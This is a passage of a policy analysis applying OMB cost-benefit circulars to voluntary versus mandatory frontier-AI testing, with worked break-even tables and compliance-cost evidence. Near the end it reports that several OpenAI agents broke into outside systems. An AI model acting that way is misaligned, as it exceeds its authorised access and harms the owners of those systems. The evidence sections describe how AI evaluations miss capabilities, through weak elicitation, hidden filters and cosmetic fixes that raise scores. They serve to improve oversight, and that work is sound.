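Good data on voluntary AI programmes are scarce, so analysts must estimate much of what the programmes achieve, and which option looks best can depend on the accounting rules. OMB's Circular A-4 covers regulations, while its Circular A-94 covers decisions to start, renew or expand federal programmes whose measurable benefits or costs last at least three years, which would include a larger CAISI or a long research programme. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) revoked a 2023 revision of A-94 and restored the 1992 text, about two months after the White House ordered that A-4's own 2023 revision be revoked and its earlier text restored.

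Agencies must follow OMB's *Guidelines and Discount Rates for Benefit-Cost Analysis of Federal Programs* (Circular A-94, 1992) in any analysis they send OMB to support a budget request. A-94 mostly agrees with A-4, but the two differ on taxes, discount rates and uncertainty. Anyone comparing a mandate with a spending programme should therefore apply the same rules to both.

### What the baseline already includes

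For frontier AI, the baseline includes the five developers' testing agreements, CAISI's existing budget and the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The analysis does not count what these already achieve as a benefit of a new programme or a mandate.

If Congress raised CAISI's budget by the $16 million the President requested, the benefit would be the extra tests and whatever developers fixed because of them. Under A-94, analysts should use past costs and benefits only as evidence about the future. CAISI's discovery of flaws in ChatGPT Agent is therefore a reason to expect more testing to find more flaws, but not a benefit of the increase. A-94 also warns about subsidies for things that would happen anyway, which is the displacement problem with research grants.

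A federal mandate faces the same test. California's SB-53 already requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Developers usually release the same model across the country, so a state law can protect people well beyond that state. An analysis of the FRONTIER Act would therefore count only the benefits of what the Act added, such as emergency orders to suspend a model.

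The Act as introduced would also displace some state regulation, so the analyst would have to subtract the protection lost. Suppose the displaced state laws prevent $100 million of expected harm a year and the federal law would prevent $160 million. The federal law's benefit would be $60 million a year, plus any savings from following one set of rules instead of several. Trahan's reported rewrite would override only the less strict state laws, so it should lose less protection but also save developers less.

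Dudley (2025), in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*, argues that overriding the states has another cost, because governments can learn what works by comparing different state rules. She limits this argument to problems that do not disrupt interstate commerce. Companies sell frontier models in every state, so the lost learning is probably a modest cost here, though hard to value in dollars.

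### A baseline in which companies keep their promises

The analyst must also forecast how many safety pledges developers will keep. Suppose frontier AI would cause $700 million in expected harm a year under existing laws and testing, or $600 million if developers also kept every pledge. A mandate would lower expected harm to $500 million in either case. Compliance would cost developers $150 million, including $60 million for measures they had already pledged to take.

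| Share of pledges kept without the mandate | Mandate's benefit | Mandate's added cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | $150 million | $50 million |
| Half | $150 million | $120 million | $30 million |
| All | $100 million | $90 million | $10 million |

If an analyst assumes that companies will keep all their pledges, the mandate's measured benefit falls by half. Its added cost also falls, because developers would be paying for some of the work anyway. Adjusting only the benefit would turn a gain of $10 million into a loss of $50 million.

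NHTSA adjusted both costs and benefits in its braking rule, where it assumed full voluntary adoption. The same assumption would be hard to defend for AI, because companies have followed the White House commitments unevenly and Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause. A-4 allows more than one baseline when the choice of baseline would change the result, so an analyst could show results for both partial and full compliance.

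The forecast is harder if companies keep their pledges partly because they fear a mandate. If Congress ruled out legislation, companies might do less, and a baseline based on their current behaviour would overstate what voluntary action could achieve on its own.

### Who pays, and what counts as a cost

Developers would pay the direct costs of a mandate, such as audits, reports and delayed releases. They could pass some of these costs on to customers through higher prices and to workers through lower wages. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) explains this for carbon regulation. Taxpayers would pay for most of a testing or research programme. The analyst counts a dollar spent by a developer the same as a dollar spent by the Treasury when calculating net benefits, and reports separately who gains and who loses.

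The cost of using a resource is the value of what it could have produced elsewhere, which may differ from its price in the federal budget. Suppose CAISI pays $169,000 a year to a researcher whose work would have been worth $500,000 to a developer. Society gives up $500,000 of work, but the budget shows only the salary. CAISI's low salaries therefore understate its cost, though the researcher may also do more good at CAISI.

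A voluntary programme also uses developers' resources. Their engineers spend time helping the testers, and the developers may postpone a release. By agreeing to this, a developer shows that it expects to gain overall, but its customers have no say in any delay. During a delay, they lose consumer surplus, which is the value of the new model to them above its price.

If only one developer voluntarily delays a new model, its customers may buy from a competitor. Much of the lost revenue then goes to the competitor, so society loses far less than the developer does. Customers can't switch to another new model when a mandate delays them all, so a week's delay can cost society more under a mandate than when one company volunteers, although the mandate also delays more of the risk.

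Payments that only move money from one group to another are transfers, and both circulars exclude them from net benefits. If a developer pays a $5 million fee under the FRONTIER Act and the Commerce Department spends $3 million of it on reviewers, the real cost is $3 million, because those reviewers could have done other work. The remaining $2 million is a transfer to the government. Adding the fee to the department's spending would count the cost of the reviewers twice. Penalties are also transfers, but the legal work of disputing them is a real cost.

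A research grant that pays for new work is a real cost, even though the money passes from taxpayers to scientists, because the research uses scientists' time and computing power. If the grant only replaces money a developer would have spent on the same project, it is closer to a transfer and adds little safety.

### The 25-cent charge for taxation

Taxes usually cost the economy more than the revenue they raise. A tax on wages, for example, may lead someone to work fewer hours, and society loses the value of that work without the Treasury gaining anything. Economists call this loss the excess burden. A-94 estimates it at 25 cents per dollar of revenue, so

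$100 million in public spending × 1.25 = $125 million in total cost.

The first $100 million pays for staff, computers and contractors. The other $25 million is an estimate of the activity that the taxes discourage.

The charge applies to public investments that benefit society in ways other than saving the government money, so it covers both testing and safety research. It belongs in a supplementary analysis, and the main result should still use $100 million. The charge would raise the cost of the President's proposed CAISI increase from $16 million to $20 million, and the cost of the Institute for Progress's "equipped" CAISI from $84 million to $105 million. At $10 million per life, a ten-year, $1 billion research programme would have to prevent 125 expected deaths to break even, instead of 100.

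A-94 lets analysts use a different rate if they have specific evidence for it. The rate is zero for a programme funded by charges that work like market prices. The FRONTIER Act's fee may not qualify for the zero rate, since a developer can't decline the service and keep operating. But the fee would fall on the activity that creates the risk, so discouraging a little of that activity may not be a pure loss. A rate below 25 percent seems reasonable.

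A-4 has no matching charge for the costs that a mandate imposes on companies. This can favour the mandate unfairly, because a rule that raises the price of AI also discourages some useful purchases, much as a tax would. A mandate also needs public money for officials to enforce it. If a rule cost developers $150 million and the government $20 million, a consistent supplementary analysis would put the total at

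$150 million + ($20 million × 1.25) = $175 million.

Any further loss from higher AI prices would need a separate estimate. The charge can raise a programme's cost by at most a quarter, so it matters most when two options are close.

### Discount rates

A-4 uses two discount rates. The 7 percent rate approximates the pre-tax return on private investment and suits costs that displace investment. The 3 percent rate approximates how much people prefer consuming now to consuming later. Under A-94, analysts use 7 percent for the main estimate of a public programme and test how other rates would change the result.

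The rate hardly affects testing if developers fix the flaws within weeks. It matters much more for research. If the government spends $100 million now on a method that developers adopt in ten years, the benefit at that point has to reach

$100 million × 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $197 million at 7 percent, or
$100 million × 1.03¹⁰ ≈ $134 million at 3 percent.

Adding the charge for taxation raises the figures to $246 million and $168 million. The same discounting applies to a mandate that imposes costs today to prevent a catastrophe in ten years. Using A-94's main rate for research and A-4's lower rate for the mandate would make research look worse for no good reason.

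The 7 percent discount rate is also controversial. Cordes thinks a default of about 3 percent would be easier to defend, with 2 percent as a lower alternative and 4 or 5 percent as an upper one. At 2 percent, the research would need to produce only $122 million in benefits in ten years, before any charge for taxation. A-4 also lets analysts add a rate below 3 percent when a decision has important effects on future generations, as preventing human extinction would.

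### Benefits that are uncertain or have no price

For rules with annual economic effects of $1 billion or more, A-4 requires a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty. The analyst gives a range of possible values for each important quantity, says how likely each value is, and calculates the resulting range of net benefits. Commerce's rules under the FRONTIER Act could reach that threshold if the department claimed large benefits from preventing a catastrophe. OMB recommends similar methods for spending programmes but sets no such threshold, so a small testing budget could receive much less scrutiny even if its benefits were just as uncertain.

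Suppose an AI catastrophe would cause $1 trillion in losses, and a programme would cut its yearly probability by a tenth. If the starting probability is 1 in 10,000, the programme prevents $10 million of expected harm a year. If it is 1 in 100, the programme prevents $1 billion. At a cost of $100 million, the programme breaks even when

starting probability = $100 million / (10% × $1 trillion) = 1 in 1,000.

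Including the tax charge would move that point to 1 in 800. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred about the starting probability, so an analyst should put far more effort into estimating it than into the tax charge or the discount rate.

The expected loss may also understate what people would pay for protection. A catastrophe would leave much of the country poorer, and a dollar is worth more to people who have fewer of them. A-94 says analysts generally shouldn't lower the discount rate to account for this. They can sometimes estimate a certainty-equivalent, the fixed loss people would consider as bad as the risk.

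Under A-4, when analysts cannot put a dollar value on an effect, they should count it in physical units, such as the number of serious flaws found, and they should describe whatever they cannot count. For frontier AI, these effects should include useful research that a delayed model might have done, as well as harm to democratic institutions or public trust. Williams and Ellig insist in *Regulatory Oversight* that an agency needs evidence that a rule will produce such effects. Supporters therefore need evidence to claim "public confidence" as a benefit of a mandate or "innovation" as a benefit of a pledge.

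When two options would give the same protection, an analyst can use cost-effectiveness analysis to compare them without putting a dollar value on a catastrophe. If federal testers and mandatory private auditors could examine the same ten models equally well, the analyst would only have to ask which costs less. Under A-94, this method doesn't require the 25 percent charge, and it discounts at the Treasury's borrowing rate instead of 7 percent. But voluntary testing and mandatory audits rarely protect people equally, because a developer can refuse voluntary testing, so this method will seldom be enough to choose between them.

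Both circulars focus on effects within the United States and report foreign effects separately. If a catastrophe killed the same share of people in every country, the main estimate would leave out about 96 percent of the deaths. This exclusion lowers the measured benefit of every option. Cordes suggests that Americans would pay something to prevent harm abroad, though less than they would to prevent the same harm at home, and that analysts could show a range of values for preventing foreign harm.

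### Executive Order 14192

The deregulation order of January 2025 limits new regulations regardless of their net benefits. For each new regulation, an agency must name ten to repeal and, as far as the law allows, use the savings to offset the new rule's cost (Federal Register, 2025). For fiscal 2025, the order required the total cost of new rules, after savings from repeals, to be "significantly less than zero". For later years, OMB's director sets a limit for each agency. *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025) applies the ten-for-one requirement to 2025 and beyond.

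These limits apply only to costs, not benefits. Suppose a new AI rule would cost $100 million and prevent $500 million of harm, for a net gain of $400 million. To offset its cost, the agency repeals ten rules that together cost $100 million and bring benefits of $300 million. The repeals lose a net $200 million, so the package gains only $200 million. The order could also improve the result if the agency repealed rules whose costs exceeded their benefits.

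A $100 million testing programme with benefits of $150 million would have net benefits of $50 million, or $25 million after the charge for taxation. The agency could start it without repealing anything, so the order makes testing easier to adopt than the mandate, even though the mandate would do much more good in this example. But Congress must appropriate the money for testing.

The order's definition of a regulation includes guidance documents, policy statements and agreements between agencies, so as written it could apply to NIST's voluntary guidance or CAISI's agreement to evaluate models for federal buyers. But OMB must exempt anything that imposes minimal costs on the private sector, and both probably qualify. The order also exempts regulations concerning national or homeland security. That exemption might cover rules under the AI Kill Switch Act, since the Department of Homeland Security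 would write them, but it would be less likely to cover a general disclosure or audit rule from Commerce.

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would have to write the rules the statute required, regardless of OMB's limit. The order would mainly affect optional rules and how strict Commerce made the required ones. In an A-4-style analysis, the order is best treated as an obstacle to adoption. The effects of the repeals belong in the totals only if the agency would otherwise have kept those rules.

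Outsiders have had trouble checking how the order works. The government is supposed to publish *The Unified Agenda*, its list of planned rules, twice a year. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, found that by mid-2026 no edition had come out after the late spring 2025 one, so it counted significant rules itself (CEI's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026)). The gap could affect AI rules directly, because the order normally requires OMB's written approval for any rule missing from the latest agenda.

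Repeals may also receive less analysis than new rules. OMB's *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions* aims to speed up their review, and argues that many executive orders on rulemaking were not designed with deregulation in mind. Faster review saves time when a rule is plainly obsolete, but if an agency repeals ten useful rules to make room for an AI mandate, a quick review could miss much of the mandate's cost.

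### How seriously agencies take the alternatives

Dudley points out that the 2003 circular presumes against mandatory uniform quality standards where voluntary standards, or telling buyers and users about the hazard, would deal with the problem adequately. An agency needs especially strong evidence to overcome that presumption. But a warning to customers does little to protect people who don't use an AI model but might die in an attack planned with it, so the presumption should carry less weight for catastrophic risk than for ordinary product quality.

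*Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (Clark, 2025) lists the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission among the independent agencies that must now make the same comparison before writing a rule.

In practice, the quality of these assessments has varied widely. The Mercatus Center also found that 38 of the 87 analyses it scored from 2008 and 2009 contained nothing on the cost-effectiveness of the alternatives. The analysis for one health department rule considered no alternatives, on the grounds that Congress had required that specific regulation. The Labor Department's analysis of a crane safety rule mentioned that unsafe firms may pay higher wages or insurance premiums, but dismissed these incentives without citing evidence.

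Other agencies have analyzed alternatives of this kind. The Energy Department considered nine alternatives to its 2008 lighting standards, some of them non-regulatory. For a meat-labelling rule in 2009, the Agriculture Department estimated that the alternatives would cost between $291,000 and $2.2 million per life saved, depending on how well each worked. An AI analysis could also use a range for effectiveness, although it would have far less evidence behind the numbers.

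These scores have limits beyond their age. Mercatus tends to favour market solutions over regulation. It scored what agencies wrote, so an agency could have seriously considered an option but left it out of the document. A long list of poorly estimated alternatives might also score better than a short, careful one. A weak analysis doesn't prove that the agency chose the wrong policy. Some gaps may come from a shortage of staff. Cordes expects that agencies would need to invest in more analytical capacity before they could meet more ambitious standards.

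Williams and Ellig suggest ways to tell whether an agency decided first and analysed later. One warning sign is that the analysis covers the chosen option fully and the others in a few lines. Another is that the rule grew out of negotiations with interested parties long before anyone finished the analysis. The same signs can also show that officials settled on a voluntary policy in advance. The White House negotiated its Accord with six companies that would have had to obey a mandate, so an analysis that now favoured the Accord would deserve as much suspicion as one Commerce wrote to defend a finished rule.

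## When would a binding rule beat voluntary testing?

Writing down every assumption and checking which ones change the answer helps keep an analysis from merely defending a decision already made. This section applies that method to two options. Under voluntary testing, developers choose whether to give CAISI their most capable models and what to do about its findings. Under a testing mandate, they must submit those models before release and fix any serious danger that testers find. All the inputs are assumptions chosen to illustrate the method, not estimates of AI risk.

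### How testing reduces risk

For testing to prevent a catastrophe, the developer has to submit the dangerous model, the testers have to notice the danger, and the developer has to deal with it. So

risk reduction = participation × detection × correction.

Participation is the share of developers that take part, weighted by the risk their models pose. Detection is the chance that testers find a danger in a model they examine. Correction is the share of the detected danger that the developer removes by fixing the model, restricting it or holding it back. Testing does not reduce risk if any of the three is zero.

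Multiplying them assumes that they are independent, which is a little optimistic. The most serious flaws can also be the most expensive to fix, so a developer may fix nine small ones and leave a tenth that matters more than the other nine combined. This problem is probably worse when the developer can refuse.

### The comparison

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cause $1 trillion in losses and, with neither a binding rule nor voluntary testing, has a 0.5 percent chance of happening each year. The expected loss is then $5 billion a year.

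| Assumption or result | Voluntary testing | Testing mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Detection | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Correction | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Risk reduction | 12% | 26.5% |
| Yearly benefit | $600 million | $1,323 million |
| Yearly cost | $125 million | $1,000 million |
| Net benefit | $475 million | $323 million |

Both cost figures cover public spending (with the charge for taxation), developers' staff and computing, and delayed releases.

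The mandate prevents more than twice as much harm but is still the worse choice. It adds about $723 million in benefits for $875 million in extra cost, so society loses $152 million a year by choosing it. The two options break even when the yearly probability of catastrophe is

$875 million / ($1 trillion × (26.46% − 12%)) ≈ 0.61 percent.

The benefits of voluntary testing exceed its costs once the probability passes about 0.10 percent, and those of the mandate do so at about 0.38 percent. Between 0.38 and 0.61 percent, voluntary testing is the better option, but an analyst who compared the mandate only with doing nothing would recommend the mandate.

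The margin is very thin. A 0.5 percent yearly chance of catastrophe adds up to 4.9 percent over ten years, and a 0.61 percent yearly chance adds up to 5.9 percent. Nobody can measure the risk well enough to tell the two apart.

Most of the mandate's advantage comes from correction. Raising voluntary participation to 0.98, with nothing else changed, would increase the risk reduction from voluntary testing from 12 percent to 14.7 percent, while raising only correction to 0.9 would increase it to 21.6 percent. Getting the last few developers to sign up would reduce risk much less than getting all of them to act on what testers find, unless those last few are unusually dangerous.

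### Changing one assumption at a time

| Change from the starting assumptions | Voluntary testing reduces risk by | Mandate reduces risk by | Break-even yearly probability | Better option at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 26.5% | 0.61% | Voluntary, by $152 million |
| Absent developers carry half the risk | 7.5% | 26.5% | 0.46% | Mandate, by $73 million |
| Detection under the mandate falls to 0.1 | 12% | 8.8% | None | Voluntary, by $1,034 million |
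| The mandate requires tests but not fixes | 12% | 14.7% | 3.2% | Voluntary, by $740 million |
| Detection is 0.6 under both options | 24% | 52.9% | 0.30% | Mandate, by $571 million |
| The mandate costs $500 million | 12% | 26.5% | 0.26% | Mandate, by $348 million |

In the second row, voluntary participation falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The mandate becomes the better choice once participation drops below about 0.6. Participation could be 0.5 even if four out of five developers took part, if the fifth carried half the risk.

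Detection under the mandate might fall to 0.1 if Congress tripled the number of models that testers had to examine and gave them no more staff. The mandate would then reduce risk by less than voluntary testing, at eight times the cost. Voluntary testing would be the better choice at any probability of catastrophe, because a higher probability would add more to its value than to the mandate's. If legal powers of access instead raised detection under the mandate from 0.3 to 0.34, the original ranking would reverse and the mandate would be the better choice.

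Better testing under both options also favours the mandate, because a finding is more likely to lead to a fix under a mandate. The mandate becomes the better option once detection under both passes about 0.36. Spending on testers makes voluntary testing more useful, but it would make a later mandate even more useful, so the government would still have to decide whether to adopt one.

The fourth row matters for drafting. If a law makes developers submit to tests but lets them ignore the results, correction stays at 0.5 and the mandate loses most of its advantage over voluntary testing.

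Foreign developers weaken the case for the mandate too. Suppose a fifth of the total risk comes from foreign companies that neither option reaches, and the participation figures apply only to the rest. The mandate still costs $1 billion but reduces the total risk by less, so its break-even probability rises from 0.61 to 0.76 percent.

### Evidence on participation and correction

There seems to be no public estimate of each developer's share of the total risk, so the 0.8 is a guess. The Congressional Research Service notes that CAISI's first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. So even when a company is known to have signed, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it submitted its riskiest model.

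The 0.98 for the mandate assumes strong enforcement. One bill in Congress would create a compulsory testing programme in the Energy Department. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and could not deploy a covered model or publish its weights unless they complied. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the minimum penalty of $1 million a day as high enough to hurt even the largest companies. That is doubtful, because a developer with $65 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $178 million a day, so the minimum fine would cost it less than 1 percent of its sales. Deterring such a developer would require larger fines or a court order to withdraw the model.

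Companies can also obey a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) calls this "avoision", conduct in the grey area between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. Companies have a reason to escape as many of the EU AI Act's requirements as they can because compliance is expensive, but also to stay within the letter of the law because fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue. Under a US testing mandate, a developer might split a system into parts that each fall below the testing threshold, or submit a version that differs from the one it later sells. Either would reduce real participation in testing without any company openly refusing.

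There are better anecdotes about whether developers fix the flaws that testing finds, but no better data. OpenAI fixed the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, and it later shelved a model that had failed the company's own tests. Nobody outside the testing programmes knows how many findings developers left unfixed, so these cases can't show how often developers act on them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how safeguards fail, points out that people may misunderstand what a finding means, or may understand it and let other priorities override it. A mandate can address the problem of competing priorities by requiring a fix, but it does little to prevent misunderstanding.

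A fix can also be partly cosmetic. *FUSE* (2026), a method for evaluating dangerous capabilities, warns that a developer can improve its score by adding a filter in front of the model without reducing what the model itself can do. If a mandate accepted a better score as proof of correction, the recorded figure might be 0.9 while the actual protection was much weaker, particularly against someone who had stolen the weights.

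### Evidence on missed capabilities

A tester can miss a dangerous capability by setting the model up badly. Getting a model to show the most it can do is called elicitation, and it involves better prompts, software tools and more attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, cites METR research in which elicitation affected results on some AI agent tasks much more than the model version did. It also cites staff at Apollo Research, another evaluation group, who observed that models that fail a task without tools often succeed with them. A government tester with a weak set-up could therefore examine the newest model and report roughly the abilities of an older one.

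Hidden filters are another source of error because an outside tester can easily mistake them for a model's lack of knowledge. *FUSE* tested 12 models for chemical and biological dangers, with a smaller cyber pilot, and found that the rate at which providers silently filtered requests ranged from zero to 78.6 percent. A private auditor working under a mandate would therefore need the kind of reduced-safeguard access that CAISI often gets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes "deep, secure access to non-public information" in its definition of a proper audit.

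Some dangers appear only when a model works with other systems, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explains that testers can miss them by examining each component separately. The coordinated attack on Hugging Face fits this description. An evaluation also goes out of date when the developer connects the model to more powerful tools or offers it to different users.

These findings show how testers can miss a danger, but not what share of dangers they miss. An analyst can't convert the 78.6 percent filtering rate into a detection rate, because a filtered request isn't the same as an undetected capability. The 0.3 in the comparison is therefore another guess. Researchers could replace it with a measurement by training known dangerous behaviours into test models and counting how many an independent team finds, though they would still learn little about dangers that nobody had thought to plant.

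A mandate could improve or weaken detection. Legal access to the weights should help. But *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on estimating frontier AI risk, cites economic research by Callander and Li suggesting that a regulator may be less able to extract private information from AI companies as more of them enter the field. Engineers who helped CAISI willingly might also become more guarded once a finding could block a release, and lawyers might insist on reviewing every answer.

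### Evidence on what a mandate costs

The closest federal precedent is a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 under President Biden's AI order. President Trump revoked the order four months later. Companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or had a very large computing cluster, would have had to notify the department every quarter and then answer questions about their security measures and safety test results within 30 days.

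The proposal in the Federal Register (2024) would cover an estimated zero to 15 companies and take them an estimated 5,000 hours a year in total, or about two and a half full-time jobs. If lawyers did all of the work at $100 an hour, it would cost $500,000.

According to Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, the US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that this estimate was much too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Even at the top of that range, 15 companies would pay about $12 million a year, or roughly 1 percent of the $1 billion the comparison assumes.

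Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the work in the first year. They answered 280, 380 and 1,140 hours per company, while the official total comes to 333 hours each if divided among 15 companies. He takes this as a sign that officials underestimate the work of compliance, but one answer was lower than the official figure and none is a measurement. He also cites better evidence, a 2018 review of 200 official paperwork estimates by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

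Published estimates for other AI rules vary enormously, mostly because they cover different things:

| Measure | Published estimate | Why it can't stand in for the mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary NIST guidelines on AI assessment | One employee, about $1 million in total | No testing |
| Commerce's proposed reporting rule | 5,000 hours a year | Reports existing tests but doesn't require new ones |
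| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | About $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year per system | Covers products such as hiring tools |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 0.07% to 1.34% of total investment per model | Covers models up to 10²⁶ operations |
| California privacy rules | About $3.4 billion in the first year | Covers tens of thousands of ordinary businesses |

The estimate for the voluntary guidelines comes from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2024). The figures for high-risk systems come from Germany's Federal Statistical Office, as reported in *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites other estimates for the EU law of up to €400,000 per system, or as much as 17 percent of development costs. If both described the same system, it would have cost only about €2.4 million to develop, far less than a frontier model. Applying the 17 percent to a model that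 cost billions would be a mistake, because much compliance work doesn't grow in proportion to a model's size.

The percentages for general-purpose models are more relevant. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) calls these costs negligible and uses them to argue for stricter rules. The organization therefore had a reason to favor low estimates, although it describes its assumptions as very conservative. At the highest percentage it gives, developers would have to invest about $75 billion a year in covered models before compliance cost $1 billion.

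California's total mainly reflects the number of businesses, since its risk assessment rule would cost each one about $6,768 in the first year. Rinehart's estimate that the state's rules on automated decisions would cost $18 billion to $28 billion over ten years needs caution. The official inputs he uses are $835 million in the first year and at most $250 million in each later year, which add up to at most about $3.1 billion before discounting.

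The largest figure in the debate is a claim by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is almost no help in judging a federal testing mandate. A new mandate may not produce such savings anyway, because the rewritten FRONTIER Act would still leave stricter state laws in force, according to the summary Trahan released on 19 November.

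These estimates leave out the tests themselves and the delay to releases, the two things most likely to make a testing mandate expensive. Paperwork alone is unlikely to approach $1 billion. On the assumptions used earlier for federal purchasing, a week's delay could cost one large developer between $62.5 million and $625 million in profit, depending on how many sales it lost for good. If testing ran alongside the developer's own final checks and rarely held up a release, the mandate could easily cost less than $848 million, and below that figure it would be the better choice.

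### Objections to expected values

The comparison requires multiplying the loss from an AI catastrophe by its probability, but nobody has seen such a loss or can measure how likely it is. Insurers face a milder version of this problem with cyberattacks. *Dark Speculation* cites a review of cyberinsurance methods, which found that even advanced models of widespread losses depend almost entirely on observed events and are corrected as claims come in. AI catastrophes have no claims history, so the paper proposes adding imagined scenarios, whose likelihood and cost underwriters would then assess. This forces experts to explain how a disaster would unfold, but a vivid story can also make an unlikely event seem probable.

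A second difficulty is that a large enough loss can justify almost anything. If the loss were the death of everyone in the United States, valued at $10 million per person, it would rise from $1 trillion to $3,400 trillion. The mandate would then beat voluntary testing even if the yearly probability were only about 1 in 560,000. Many people would reasonably reject a policy that rested on a probability so small and so poorly supported, because an analyst could justify the same policy with a made-up danger if it were terrible enough.

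Shulman and Thornley see a related problem in arguments that count all future generations. These arguments imply that society should reduce the risk of extinction even if people alive now must make extreme sacrifices, a standard that a democratic government can't adopt. Their own case doesn't rely on future generations, but neither does the $3,400 trillion figure, so the problem remains.

The value that agencies place on a life may also be too high for catastrophic risks. Jones calculates that, at $10 million per life, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, which is more than a year of GDP per person. Agencies get their values mainly from choices about much smaller risks, such as the extra pay that workers accept for a slightly more dangerous job. People can't spend money they don't have, so applying those values to a national catastrophe probably overstates what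 they would pay to avoid it.

Also, a mandate that breaks even overall may combine a cheap requirement that prevents most of the harm with an expensive one that prevents very little. Suppose $200 million of the mandate's cost paid for tests that never found anything new. Dropping those tests would cut the break-even probability from 0.61 to 0.47 percent without reducing protection.

Circular A-4 suggests break-even analysis when numbers are missing. An analyst can show that the mandate beats voluntary testing if the probability of catastrophe exceeds 0.61 percent, without having to claim a specific probability such as 0.5 percent. Officials and the public can then ask whether a risk that high is believable and what evidence supports it.

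Break-even analysis doesn't settle the matter when reasonable estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, as they would here if experts' answers ranged from 0.01 to 1 percent. The threshold also changes with the other assumptions, from 0.26 percent for a cheap mandate to 3.2 percent for one that requires tests but no fixes. An analyst should publish thresholds for several versions of the mandate, because a single threshold would look more certain than it is.

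Someone still has to judge which side of the line is more plausible. *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022) proposes a regular process run by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the part of OMB that reviews rules. The office would consider regulation, research subsidies and new legislation together, with help from other agencies and at least one round of public comment. For AI, it could publish a range for each input, with its reasons. OMB already has the economists for this but would have to borrow people who know how to test a model.

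## Should voluntary measures come before binding rules, alongside them or instead of them?

An analyst can give useful advice about timing without knowing whether the risk is above or below a break-even point. The government could start with voluntary testing and add legal duties later, or run both together. The order matters because the threat of a law affects what companies will do voluntarily, which in turn affects whether Congress passes the law.

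### Who wants what

The Trump administration prefers voluntary measures to new legal duties. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that it has opposed binding AI safety mandates, and MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that it objects to regulation it sees as an obstacle to innovation. Trump has declared himself "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his administration's term for AI. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that critics close to the White House say OpenAI and Anthropic want rules that would protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. Londono instead defends the White House Accord as a set of promises that existing law can partly enforce.

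The administration is open to some legislation. Earlier in 2026, it asked Congress for a national framework that would displace many state AI laws, according to Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026).

Others want better standards before Congress imposes duties based on them. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, told a Washington panel in December that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards. He suggested starting from established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a policy commentary, doubts that the government's own safety standard will be good, because many of the senior officials involved are new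 to AI policy. CAISI's small staff and frequent changes of director strengthen this argument. Voluntary testing would give officials time to learn the work before they had to enforce rules.

The sponsors of the pending bills want binding duties now, and since September 2026 OpenAI has agreed with them. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on the company's behalf for mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting. He wrote that industry standards should "complement—not replace" these rules, and that waiting too long is now a greater risk than an imperfect first step. OpenAI called for the rules after several of its agents broke into outside systems, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

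OpenAI may also gain from burdening its competitors. Lehane wants the rules to cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories, which would spare small companies. But a growing competitor would face the cost of complying once it reached the frontier.

Safety groups want binding federal duties too, but many of them won't give up state laws in exchange. In June Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the override a "generational mistake", and the Alliance for Secure AI also opposed it but praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

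Some lawmakers support both voluntary and binding measures. Obernolte sponsors both the FRONTIER Act and the bill that would give CAISI's voluntary testing a statutory basis. Crowell & Moring describes a bill from Rep. Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, to support voluntary reporting of AI flaws. Ross's bill could work alongside a duty to report serious incidents, since companies and researchers may describe a near miss more freely when the law doesn't require them to.

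### Reluctant developers and outdated rules

Supporters of voluntary measures can point out that most leading US developers already have testing agreements or have signed the Accord. Supporters of a mandate worry about the developers that haven't, and about what the others will do when cooperation conflicts with their interests. OpenAI's change of mind is some evidence that these worries are justified. OpenAI could follow strict rules without a law, so its request for one suggests that it doesn't expect its competitors to do the same.

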